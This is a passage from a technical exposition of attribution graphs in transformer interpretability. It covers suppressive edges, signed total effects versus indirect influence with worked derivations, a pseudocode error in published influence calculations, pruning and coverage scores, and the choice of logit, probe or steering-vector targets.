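This kind of inhibition can be the most important part of a mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model attempts an answer, including a false one, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, and a standard graph can't show this. Lindsey and colleagues make the broader point that attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another. They list finding the important suppressive edges as an open problem.

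Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph as a target and compute its incoming edges in the usual way. Choosing which feature to add is difficult because there are tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and examined the features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when the researcher already has a suitable contrast in mind.

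One suggestion for searching without a hypothesis is to look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. Li's results indicate that such a search should use both a feature's distance from the activation threshold and its predicted change. Li ranked inactive TopK features in different ways to predict which would switch on when another feature was set to zero, then selected as many from the top of each ranking as had actually switched on. Ranking by distance alone was right 43% of the time, and ranking by largest predicted increase was almost never right. Using both measures was right 85% of the time.

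Even a perfect search that removes one inhibitor at a time would miss redundant inhibition. If two inhibitors each contribute −8 and the other sources contribute 6, the preactivation is −10. Removing either inhibitor raises it only to −2, so the feature stays off.

Logits have no threshold, so negative edges into them include successful inhibition. But the graph has logit nodes for only some tokens. By default, the library from Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller group covers 95% of the probability. If inhibition pushes a token out of this group, the graph omits its logit and the edges that suppressed it unless the researcher asks for that token.

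## Direct effects, indirect influence and sums over paths

An edge weight measures only the direct effect of one node on another. Much of a feature's effect on the output may pass through other features, so researchers also need to combine edge weights along paths. They can keep the signs of the weights to predict the net change in the output, or drop them to find out which nodes took part. These two methods can give very different results for the same feature.

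A direct edge and longer paths often connect the same two nodes. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts small recurring patterns in attribution graphs and finds that feedforward loops dominate. In a feedforward loop, A feeds B, and both A and B feed C, so the edge from A to C represents only part of A's effect on C.

### Three measures of effect

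The direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is the edge weight $A_{s \to t}$. The target's preactivation would fall by this amount if the source's contribution disappeared and every other feature kept its activation.

A total effect also lets the other features respond. Measuring it requires an experiment on the model, such as removing single features, as Hanna and colleagues describe, but researchers can compute a linear version, the signed total effect, from the graph. This calculation follows the change along every path, assuming that active features stay active, inactive ones stay inactive, and error vectors, attention patterns and normalization denominators keep their values.

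Indirect influence is an unsigned score between 0 and 1. It measures how much of a target's input passes through the source when every node's input is traced backwards through the graph.

### Adding signed effects along paths

Let $W$ be the matrix of per-unit weights $w_{s \to t}$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. While a feature stays active, its activation changes by the same amount as its preactivation. If the activations first change by a vector $u$, the direct effects are $Wu$, the effects of those are $W^2u$, and so on.

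Each power of $W$ covers paths of one length. For two steps,

$$(W^2)_{ts} = \sum_m w_{m \to t}\, w_{s \to m},$$

which adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through one intermediate node $m$. The series $W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots$ therefore covers all the paths.

The series ends because edges only run from lower layers to higher ones, so the graph has no cycles. In a model with $L$ layers, the longest possible path starts at a token embedding, passes through one feature in each layer and ends at a logit, which makes $L + 1$ edges. All higher powers of $W$ are zero. If $K$ is the length of the longest path, then

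$$(I - W)(I + W + W^2 + \cdots + W^K) = I - W^{K+1} = I.$$

The second bracket is therefore the inverse of $I - W$, and subtracting $I$ leaves the sum over paths:

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum has a finite number of terms, so it converges whatever the size of the weights. An infinite series of this kind would generally converge only if the matrix were small enough.

The signed total effect is the source's activation times the corresponding entry:

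$$T_{s \to t} = a_s \left[(I - W)^{-1} - I\right]_{ts}.$$

For token embeddings and error nodes, which have no separate activation, $a_s$ is 1.

This calculation has to use $w$, because multiplying edge weights along a path gives the wrong answer. On a path from $s$ through $m$ to $t$, removing $s$ lowers the activation of $m$ by $a_s w_{s \to m}$, and each unit of that drop lowers $t$ by $w_{m \to t}$. The product of the two edge weights is

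$$A_{s \to m}\,A_{m \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to m}\; a_m\, w_{m \to t},$$

which is too large by a factor of $a_m$. It also depends on the arbitrary scale of $m$, because rescaling $m$ changes the edge into it but not the edge out of it. Products of per-unit weights don't have this problem.

### Indirect influence

Influence avoids the scale problem by multiplying shares. Ameisen and colleagues collect the unsigned shares described earlier in a matrix. They call it $A$, but it is $N$ here, because $A$ already stands for edge weights:

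$$N_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}, \qquad B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

The derivation is the same as for $W$. The entry $B_{ts}$ is the indirect influence of $s$ on $t$, and despite the name it includes the direct edge.

The influence of $s$ on $t$ is the probability that a random walk backwards from $t$ passes through $s$. At each node, the walk steps to one of that node's sources, chosen with probability equal to the source's share. It ends when it reaches a token embedding or an error node, which have no incoming edges. No walk can visit a node twice, so the score never exceeds 1. But one walk can pass through many nodes, so the scores of all the nodes usually add up to more than 1.

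The word "influence" is sometimes used differently. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines it as a signed contribution to the output logit and ranks features by its absolute value, whereas the scores from Ameisen and colleagues' procedure are already unsigned.

### An example in which the paths cancel

Suppose a feature S and an error node E feed two features, M1 and M2. S has an activation of 2 and contributes 3 to each, while E contributes 1 to each. All biases are zero and the features use ReLU, so M1 and M2 both have an activation of 4. M1 contributes +2 to a logit and M2 contributes −2.

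For the influence of S, each of M1 and M2 has half of the absolute input to the logit, and S has three quarters of the input to each:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.75.$$

For the signed total effect, each unit of S adds 1.5 to both M1 and M2. Each unit of M1 adds 0.5 to the logit, and each unit of M2 subtracts 0.5:

$$2 \times (1.5 \times 0.5 - 1.5 \times 0.5) = 0.$$

Setting S to zero confirms the second result. M1 and M2 both fall from 4 to 1, so their contributions to the logit shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, which still sum to zero.

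| Node | Direct effect on the logit | Signed total effect | Indirect influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| M1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| M2 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |

The example also shows that multiplying edge weights can give a badly wrong result. For the path from S through M1, the product is $3 \times 2 = 6$, but M1 contributes only 2 to the logit in total. The correct value for this path is 1.5.

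Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead. This would not change S's score, because M1 would become the logit's only source and S would still supply three quarters of M1's input.

The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the term "path cancellation" for what happens to S. When two causal paths from X to Z cancel, X and Z look independent in the data even though X affects Z. Methods that infer a causal graph from statistical data usually assume that this doesn't happen.

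Exact cancellation in the graph doesn't guarantee that removing S has no effect. Suppose M2 instead has a JumpReLU threshold of 2. Removing S still lowers M2's preactivation to 1, but now M2 switches off. M1 still contributes 0.5, so the logit rises from 0 to 0.5. The signed total effect remains zero because it is calculated as if M2 stayed active.

### Which measure to use

The direct effect is the right measure for finding out what activated a particular feature. It is also the only one of the three measures that is exact within the local replacement model without an assumption about which features stay active.

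The signed total effect is useful for questions about a feature's net effect, such as whether it raised or lowered the logit of the model's answer. It is most reliable for changes too small to switch features on or off. A researcher who wants to suppress an answer would learn from it that removing S would not help.

Influence is better for deciding which nodes to examine. If we left S out of the graph because its net effect is zero, we couldn't explain why M1 and M2 were active. S also changes the effects of other interventions. Removing M2 raises the logit by 2 when S is present, but by only 0.5 when it is absent.

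The library from Hanna and colleagues has interventions that roughly match these distinctions. Direct-effects patching allows only direct effects. Constrained patching, used in the steering experiments described earlier, also lets the layers after the patched range respond. Iterative patching, the default, recomputes the features inside the range as well, so it comes closest to a total effect. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can produce cascading errors because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

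Predictions over several steps have a similar problem. Li used sparse autoencoder features at one layer to predict features two layers later. The method first predicted the change in the middle layer's features, then decoded that change and passed it on. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. The median error was 0.884 with the original set of active features and 0.999 when features could switch on or off. A single derivative through both layers, without converting to features in between, had an error of 0.053.

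Decoding had lost the change in the middle layer's reconstruction error. Sums over paths in an attribution graph also omit changes in reconstruction error, because they treat error nodes as constants. Less may be lost with transcoders, because their features carry only the MLPs' responses, while the rest of a change continues along the residual stream.

### Influence on the output

A graph can contain several logits, so Ameisen and colleagues weight each one by the probability $p_k$ of its token:

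$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_k p_k\, B_{ks}.$$

If a feature has an influence of 0.75 on a token with probability 0.6, and 0.2 on a token with probability 0.3, its score is $0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51$. They call this a weighted average in the text of their paper, which would require dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the included tokens. Their pseudocode leaves out this division. Both versions rank the features in the same order.

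A feature can have a high influence score whether it raises or lowers the logits of likely tokens. In the Michael Jordan example, the basketball features raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit, and both effects increase the features' influence.

The printed pseudocode also contains an error that matters to anyone who copies it. It puts targets in rows, as this section does, but multiplies $B$ by the column of logit weights $p$ from the right. Entry $s$ of the result is

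$$(Bp)_s = \sum_k B_{sk}\, p_k,$$

which is the influence of the logits on node $s$. Logits have no outgoing edges, so every score is zero. The weights should multiply $B$ from the left, as $p^T B$. In the example with S and E, this gives 0.75 for S, 0.25 for E and 0.5 for each of M1 and M2. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly, as an average of the rows of $B$ that belong to logits.

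The node-pruning pseudocode would divide zero by zero if it were followed literally. The mistake would be harder to notice in the separate edge-pruning function, which replaces the logits' own scores with their probabilities. Only edges that lead directly into a logit would then have a nonzero score, so the function would delete every earlier edge.

Mazur and colleagues use the opposite layout, with sources in rows and targets in columns. They normalize each column and read the scores from the target's column. With that layout, multiplying by the weights from the right would be correct.

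### Pruning and coverage

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output, enough to account for about 80% of the summed influence scores. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. This score is the probability that the random walk crosses that edge. By default, they keep the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

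Two scores measure how much a graph explains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a different way to choose a transcoder's active features, defines them plainly. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than error nodes. In the random walk, this is the probability of ending at a token. The completeness score averages the fraction of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighting each node by its influence.

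For pruned graphs, removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Both scores ignore signs, and neither tests whether the model works as the graph suggests. They can also be higher when a transcoder uses more features. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs and found that a JumpReLU transcoder had the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's larger number of active features.

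Mazur and colleagues measured coverage using signed contributions. In their pruned graphs for an image generator, features accounted for an average of 84% of a text feature's preactivation, excluding biases, but only 46% of an image feature's. Error nodes accounted for 30% of an image feature's preactivation. An unsigned score could not have shown these proportions, because opposing contributions would have added to the total instead of cancelling.

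### Does influence predict the effect of removing a feature?

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn. They measured the resulting change in the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compared the logarithm of this change with the logarithms of three predictors. Influence on the output had the highest average correlation, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. This ranking suggests that paths through other features account for a meaningful part of a feature's effect.

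The Spearman correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from a second test, on pairs of features instead of the output. For a feature that reads from layer $i$, the researchers applied constrained patching from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$. Plots for three of the prompts show relatively few pairs with high influence and no effect, so near-complete cancellation of the kind that affects S may be uncommon, at least between features.

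Several choices limit what these results establish. The researchers froze attention patterns, so the tests could not detect effects that the graphs omit by design. Constrained patching also makes direct effects almost certain to appear, which probably raises the correlation for features close together. A stricter test would use only pairs connected solely through other features. However, the patch covers at most three of the layers that a cross-layer feature writes to, while influence counts all of them, which could lower the correlation.

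Mazur and colleagues ran a test in 2026 with fewer of these restrictions. They built graphs for 86 target features in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and took the 30 most influential features from each, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph. They removed each of the 30 features at one position in the original model, let every other component, including attention, respond, and measured how much the preactivations of the other 29 changed.

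| Target features | Mean Spearman correlation | Range | Mean Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 image features | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.77 |
| 35 text features | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 | 0.74 |

The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, while a few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation. The gap between them suggests that influence is better for identifying the strongest connections than for ranking the rest. Among pairs with low or moderate influence, those with similar scores could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

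Part of this scatter may arise because influence is a share of the target's input, whereas Mazur and colleagues measured the change in the preactivation without dividing by its original size. The same share of a larger input gives a larger change. The graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so graphs for randomly chosen features might do worse.

Evidence from a different kind of graph supports using frozen contributions but not the sums over paths. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) built graphs whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. They scored each component by adding up its direct interactions with later attention heads or with later MLPs over 1,000 sentences. They then removed the component's output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the scores ranked these effects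 well, with Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also found components with high scores that had little to do with the task. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Components in the first layer scored high, but they scored about as high on matched prompts without the task. In layers 2 to 6, components from the known circuit appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often when the task was absent. The first-layer components seem to act like a constant bias. A feature's high influence on one prompt may be equally generic, and a simple check is to compute its influence on a matched prompt.

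### Path length and amplification chains

The powers of $N$ also show how many steps a computation takes. The entry of $N^k$ for a logit and a token embedding is the influence that travels between them in exactly $k$ steps. Weighting each length by its influence gives an average path length from the prompt to the output:

$$\text{average length} = \frac{\sum_k k \sum_e (N^k)_{te}}{\sum_k \sum_e (N^k)_{te}}.$$

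Here $t$ is the logit and $e$ runs over the token embeddings. The denominator is the replacement score, so the average leaves out paths that start at error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path length on an analogy about capital cities was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Each had 10 million features. Shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret, and a backward walk along them is less likely to end at an error. If errors supplied 10% of every node's input, a walk of two steps would reach a token 81% of the time, but a walk of seven steps would do so only 48% of the time.

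The same arithmetic may explain why transcoders with similar completeness scores can have very different replacement scores. On a prompt about telephone interviews, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer ones scored 0.78 and 0.37. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but small losses at each step would produce a gap of this kind.

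Much of the difference in length comes from amplification, the chains of near-identical features described earlier. With per-layer transcoders, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length 7 consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1.

Amplifying information in this way may serve a practical purpose. In many models, including the 18-layer research model, the norm of the residual stream grows steadily across layers. Normalization divides by this norm, so a vector written early has less and less effect on later layers unless they add to it.

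Merging the chain makes the graph easier to read and more robust. If one Copenhagen feature were missing from a per-layer transcoder, an error node would take its place and the trace would stop there. The merged version avoids this, but it can remove steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

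## Choosing which output to attribute to

Influence scores are computed backward from an output, which the researcher has to choose. Asking why a model wrote "basketball" could mean asking why that token's logit was high, why it was higher than the logit for "football", or why the token's probability was 65%. Each question has a different target, so the backward pass starts from a different vector.

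Changing the target replaces only the output rows of the adjacency matrix. The edges between features stay the same, because they depend only on the prompt and the frozen values. But the influence scores change, so pruning keeps different features, and an adaptive search expands different features first.

### Five targets and their vectors

Let $u_k$ be the unembedding vector of token $k$, $\bar{u}$ the mean of these vectors over the vocabulary, and $p_k$ the token's probability. When the final normalization is frozen, each logit $z_k$ is a linear function of the final residual stream. A weighted sum of logits is therefore also linear, and its vector is the same weighted sum of unembedding vectors.

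| Target | Vector inserted | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of token $x$ | $u_x$ | Final stream, last position |
| Logit of $x$ minus the vocabulary mean | $u_x - \bar{u}$ | Final stream, last position |
| Logit of $x$ minus logit of $y$ | $u_x - u_y$ | Final stream, last position |
| Log-probability of $x$ | $u_x - \sum_k p_k u_k$ | Final stream, last position |
| Any other direction $\theta$ | $\theta$ | Any chosen layer and position |

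The vector for the log-probability comes from differentiating the softmax:

$$\log p_x = z_x - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_x}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_x & \text{if } k = x,\\ -p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### One feature, four attributions

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, x, y and z, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A feature directly adds 3 to the logit of x, 3 to the logit of y and nothing to the logit of z. How much does the feature contribute to x?

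| Target | Calculation | Attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 3 | 3 | How much did the feature add to x's logit? |
| Mean-centred logit | 3 − 2 | 1 | How much did it raise x compared with the average token? |
| x minus y | 3 − 3 | 0 | How much did it favor x over y? |
| Log-probability | 3 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0) | 0.3 | How fast does x's log-probability rise as the contribution grows? |

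The raw logit is the easiest of these to misread. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every $e^{z_k}$ by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change. A feature that added 3 to all three tokens' logits would have no effect on what the model writes, yet its attribution would be 3 for the raw logit and zero for the other three targets.

Those three are closely related. If the feature adds $d_k$ to the logit of token $k$, each of them is a weighted average of the feature's effects on x compared with every token:

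$$\sum_k q_k\,(d_x - d_k), \qquad \sum_k q_k = 1.$$

The choice of output determines what token x is compared with. Mean-centring gives every token the same weight $q_k$, the log-probability weights each token by its probability, and the difference between the logits of x and y puts all the weight on y.

With a realistic vocabulary, mean-centring removes a shift that affects every token but hardly corrects for a feature that raises all the plausible answers together. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens, and the feature still adds 3 to the logits of x and y and nothing to the others, which share the remaining probability of 0.1. The average effect is now only 0.00006, so the mean-centred attribution is almost exactly 3, while the log-probability attribution is still 0.3.

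### Which targets are exact

Raw logits, mean-centred logits and logit differences are linear in the final stream once the final normalization is frozen. Removing the feature's direct contribution while holding everything else fixed therefore changes each of them by exactly the attribution. The same is true of a score along a fixed direction.

Of these, the logit difference also translates directly into probabilities because it equals the log odds, $\log(p_x/p_y)$. In the example, the edges and biases must add up to $\log(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.22$.

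Log-probability is different because the softmax is nonlinear. The vector is calculated from the probabilities on the prompt, which change when a contribution is removed. In the example, removing the feature's contribution lowers the probability of x from 0.5 to about 0.17, a fall of 1.07 in log-probability, and the attribution of 0.3 is less than a third of this. Nanda's attribution patching also assumes that a chosen measurement stays locally linear.

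The attributions don't add up to the log-probability either. Together with the biases, they sum to

$$z_x - \sum_k p_k z_k = \log p_x + H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Here the sum is about 0.25, while $\log p_x$ is −0.69. A researcher who checks a log-probability graph by adding up its edges should compare the total with the first number.

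When the model is confident in a token x, every attribution to the log-probability of x is small. If x has a probability of 0.99 and y has the remaining 0.01, each attribution is 0.01 times the corresponding attribution to the logit difference between x and y. Dividing by the total absolute input removes that factor, so each node has the same influence under both targets. The two targets give different graphs only when at least three tokens have a meaningful share of the probability.

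Some attribution software offers other nonlinear targets. *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for Inseq, an open-source library for explaining text models, lists probability and entropy among the library's built-in functions. The slope of $p_x$ is the slope of its log-probability multiplied by $p_x$, so both rank sources in the same order. Entropy is riskier because the linear estimate can have the wrong sign. In the example, the slope suggests that the feature lowers the entropy by about 0.41, so removing it should raise the entropy. Removing it actually lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.83, because most of the probability moves to z.

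### The defaults in circuit-tracer

Hanna and Ameisen use circuit-tracer to compute mean-centred edges into logits. By default, the library includes ten tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

The number of logit nodes therefore depends on how concentrated the model's output probabilities are. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, all three tokens get a node, because the first two cover only 90%. A token with a probability of 0.96 would be the only one to get a node. On an open-ended prompt, ten tokens might cover only a third of the probability, and the graph would explain only that third.

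The default influence score from Ameisen and colleagues also weights logits by probability, but only after discarding the signs of the edges, so supporting a competing token raises a feature's score. The log-probability target subtracts the competing tokens' logits before the backward pass, while the signs are still present, so the same support counts against the feature.

Users can change the number of tokens and the target. Hanna and colleagues state that the library accepts arbitrary functions of the logits, such as the difference between the logits of two or more tokens. The package page for version 0.5.0 lists a demonstration that uses specific logits or directions as targets. The backward pass can only handle linear functions, so a nonlinear function has to be replaced by its slope at the prompt, which introduces the errors described above.

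### A choice between two answers

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and only two features have edges into the answers' logits. Feature F has an edge of weight 3 into both logits. Feature G has an edge of weight 1 into the first answer's logit and −1 into the second's.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first answer's input | 75% | 25% |
| Share of the second answer's input | 75% | 25% |
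| Default influence from these two logits | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Edge into the logit difference | 0 | 2 |

The default score makes F three times as influential as G. That is reasonable for explaining how the model arrived at these two candidates, since F promotes both. But F played no direct part in the choice between them, which G accounts for entirely. Anyone studying why a model preferred a wrong answer to the right one would want the second result.

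Attributing to the difference between two logits doesn't require another trace if both tokens already have nodes in the graph. The target is linear, so subtracting one logit's row from the other gives the edges into the difference, and the mean unembedding vector cancels. The influence scores need recalculating because they use absolute values. Subtracting the second answer's finished scores from the first's would give 0.075 for F and 0.025 for G, which still ranks F higher even though F did not directly affect the choice between the answers.

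Pruning based on the default target may remove features that had little influence on that target but affected the choice between the answers. The subtraction should therefore use the full graph. If the graph was built adaptively, the new target may also require expanding features that the original search left in the queue.

### Two words for the same answer

A logit difference is a poor target when the two outputs are near-synonyms. Ameisen and colleagues include the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' among their basic tests, and the expected answer is "big". Suppose a model splits its probability between "big" and "large". The difference between their logits would discard almost everything about how the model found the opposite and keep only its preference for one word over the other. The log-probability of "big" has a milder version of this problem, because it falls when the logit for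 "large" rises.

A better target treats the two words as one answer. For a set of tokens $S$ with total probability $P_S$, the log odds of an answer in the set are $\log\frac{P_S}{1 - P_S}$, and the vector to insert is

$$\sum_{k \in S} \frac{p_k}{P_S}\,u_k \;-\; \sum_{k \notin S} \frac{p_k}{1 - P_S}\,u_k.$$

If x and y in the three-token example are the synonyms, this vector is $\tfrac{5}{9}u_x + \tfrac{4}{9}u_y - u_z$. The feature that adds 3 to both now has an attribution of 3, compared with 0 when the output is the difference between x and y and 0.3 when it is the log-probability of x.

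The 3 is exact here because the feature shifts both synonyms equally and there is only one other token. In general, the weights inside each group change with the probabilities, so the result is a local approximation. Fixing the weights in advance, for instance by subtracting the logit of z from the average of the two synonyms' logits, makes the target linear. It then measures a difference between logits instead of the odds of the answer.

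The default scores already work fairly well for synonyms. They add up influence from both tokens, so features that support the shared meaning rank highly.

### When the first token doesn't settle the answer

Each logit corresponds to one token, which may be only part of the answer a researcher has in mind. In the acronym example, the 18-layer model's tokenizer represents capitals with a separate marker. That marker is already in the prompt, so the target is "dag" in lower case. The graph therefore explains the choice of letters but not their capitalization.

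The problem is worse when several answers begin with the same token. If a model might answer "New York" or "New Orleans", a graph for "New" combines the causes of both. The simplest remedy is to add "New" to the prompt and attribute to the difference between the logits of "York" and "Orleans". In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, the extra token can't change anything at the previous positions, so the old nodes and the edges between them remain valid. The new graph adds nodes at one more position.

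For the probability of a complete answer, the log-probabilities of its tokens add up:

$$\log P(\text{New York}) = \log P(\text{New}) + \log P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}).$$

Each term has its own vector at its own position. Inserting both vectors in a single backward pass gives the total attribution, but separate passes also show which token a feature contributed to. For example, a feature that supports both cities may contribute to "New" but not to the choice of "York".

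Adding tokens helps less when the question is about planning. In the accountant example from Hanna and Ameisen, the model has to write "an" before it reaches the word that requires it. Many words can follow "an", so its logit doesn't identify the planned one, and by the time "accountant" has a high logit, the article is already written. If the transcoder has a feature for the planned word, researchers can use that feature's preactivation as the target. The circuits in Ge and colleagues' 2024 work could already explain either a logit or an intermediate feature.

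### Concepts that are not tokens

Some questions have no suitable token or transcoder feature to attribute to. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform…". The model may sensibly predict "removed". A graph for "removed" explains the continuation but doesn't directly explain how the model recognized that the quotation was toxic.

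Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, uses a linear probe as the target. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. Theirs uses the difference between two means, scaled to a length of 1:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|}, \qquad S = \theta^{T} x.$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average residual stream vectors at the last token of prompts with and without the concept. The backward pass starts with $\theta$ at one layer and computes each node's contribution to the score $S$. Features above that layer have no edges into the target because they are computed after it.

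Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples of each concept. For toxicity, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one not. For truthfulness, they used true and false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

They also had to choose a layer. High accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the model forms the concept there, because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers. They therefore took the layers with close to the best accuracy and picked the one where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply.

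### Do probe graphs and token graphs find different features?

Palit and colleagues built a probe graph and a logit graph for each prompt, then removed the features found in only one of them. If the two graphs capture separate mechanisms, removing probe-only features should lower the concept score without changing the predicted token, and removing logit-only features should change the predicted token without lowering the concept score.

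| Model, concept and probe layer | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Tokens changed | Score without logit-only features | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity, 22 | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% | 101.82 | 100% |
| Gemma, truthfulness, 14 | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% | 41.84 | 100% |
| Llama, toxicity, 14 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama, truthfulness, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

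The toxicity results fit the prediction in both models, but the truthfulness results don't fit it well. Removing the probe-only features for truthfulness changed a quarter of the predicted tokens in Gemma and left the score almost unchanged in Llama. The features that appeared in both graphs mattered much more for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing them lowered the score by 38.94, almost to zero, and changed 67% of the tokens. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is weaker for truthfulness, but their conclusion that "knowing and saying" use separable circuits is broader than these results support.

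Part of the separation may also be automatic, because a feature above the probe's layer can't change the probe's score. If the logit-only group includes such features, they contribute to the near-zero changes in the score. This matters most for truthfulness in Llama, where the probe reads layer 1 of a 16-layer model. A fairer comparison would remove only features below the probe's layer. It would also remove a random group of the same size, to show how often removing that many features changes the token anyway.

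A second experiment tested whether the shape of a probe graph predicts the probe's accuracy. The researchers calculated 35 properties of the graphs, such as how concentrated the influence was, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer. A machine learning model trained on these averages ranked held-out combinations by accuracy with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer.

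The test was easier than it sounds because toxicity at layer 15, for example, could be in the training data while toxicity at layer 16 was in the test data. From the middle layers on, graphs from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features. Holding out a whole concept would better test whether the pattern generalizes. The accuracies also came from a statistically corrected version of each direction, whereas the graphs explain the uncorrected version.

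### A probe's score can mislead like a raw logit

A probe classifies a prompt by comparing its score with a threshold. Palit and colleagues set the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. If a feature adds 20 to the score of every prompt, it also raises the threshold by 20, so it has no effect on the classification even though it would still have an edge of weight 20 in every graph.

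Palit and colleagues' sentiment results include a likely case of this. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and had nearly the same activation for positive and negative film reviews. They conclude that it detects the type of text, not the sentiment. Subtracting the threshold from the score doesn't help, because it changes only the bias, not the edges. A researcher could instead compare each feature's edge with its average edge on prompts from the opposite class, much as a logit difference compares one token with another.

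The graph also reflects any flaws in the probe. For the truthfulness probe, one of the most informative features fires on the names of cities and countries, and the training data included many statements about cities. The graph can help a researcher notice that a probe labelled "truthfulness" partly responds to geography. It can't show that the model has a general representation of truth, because the attribution target is the probe's direction, which may not match the concept it is named after.

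### Steering vectors as sources and targets

Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Many steering vectors are differences of means, like the probes above, so they could also serve as attribution targets. The graph would then show which features normally push the residual stream in that direction.

The main example from 2026 traces effects forward from an input instead of back from an output. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied signs of distress in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using a prompt in which a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. They added a steering vector and made it an input node in a graph of MLP neurons, then used Claude Haiku to pick out the downstream neurons related to apology and distress.

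The edges out of a steering vector have the same form as those out of a token embedding. They measure how the model responds to the vector, whereas using the vector as a target measures what produces it. A vector may strongly affect later layers even if the model's own features rarely write in that direction. It would then have large outgoing edges as a source but only weak incoming edges as a target. Successful steering with a vector is therefore not evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts.

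## Edges on one prompt and weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a researcher may also want to know how two features interact in general. Transcoders help because part of every edge between two features at the same position comes from a fixed number that depends only on the trained weights. Researchers can compute this number without running the model.

### The residual part and the attention part

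When a source and a target are at the same position, the edge weight is the sum of a residual part and an attention part:

$$A_{s \to t} = \frac{a_s}{\sigma}\,V_{st} + (\text{contribution through attention heads}).$$

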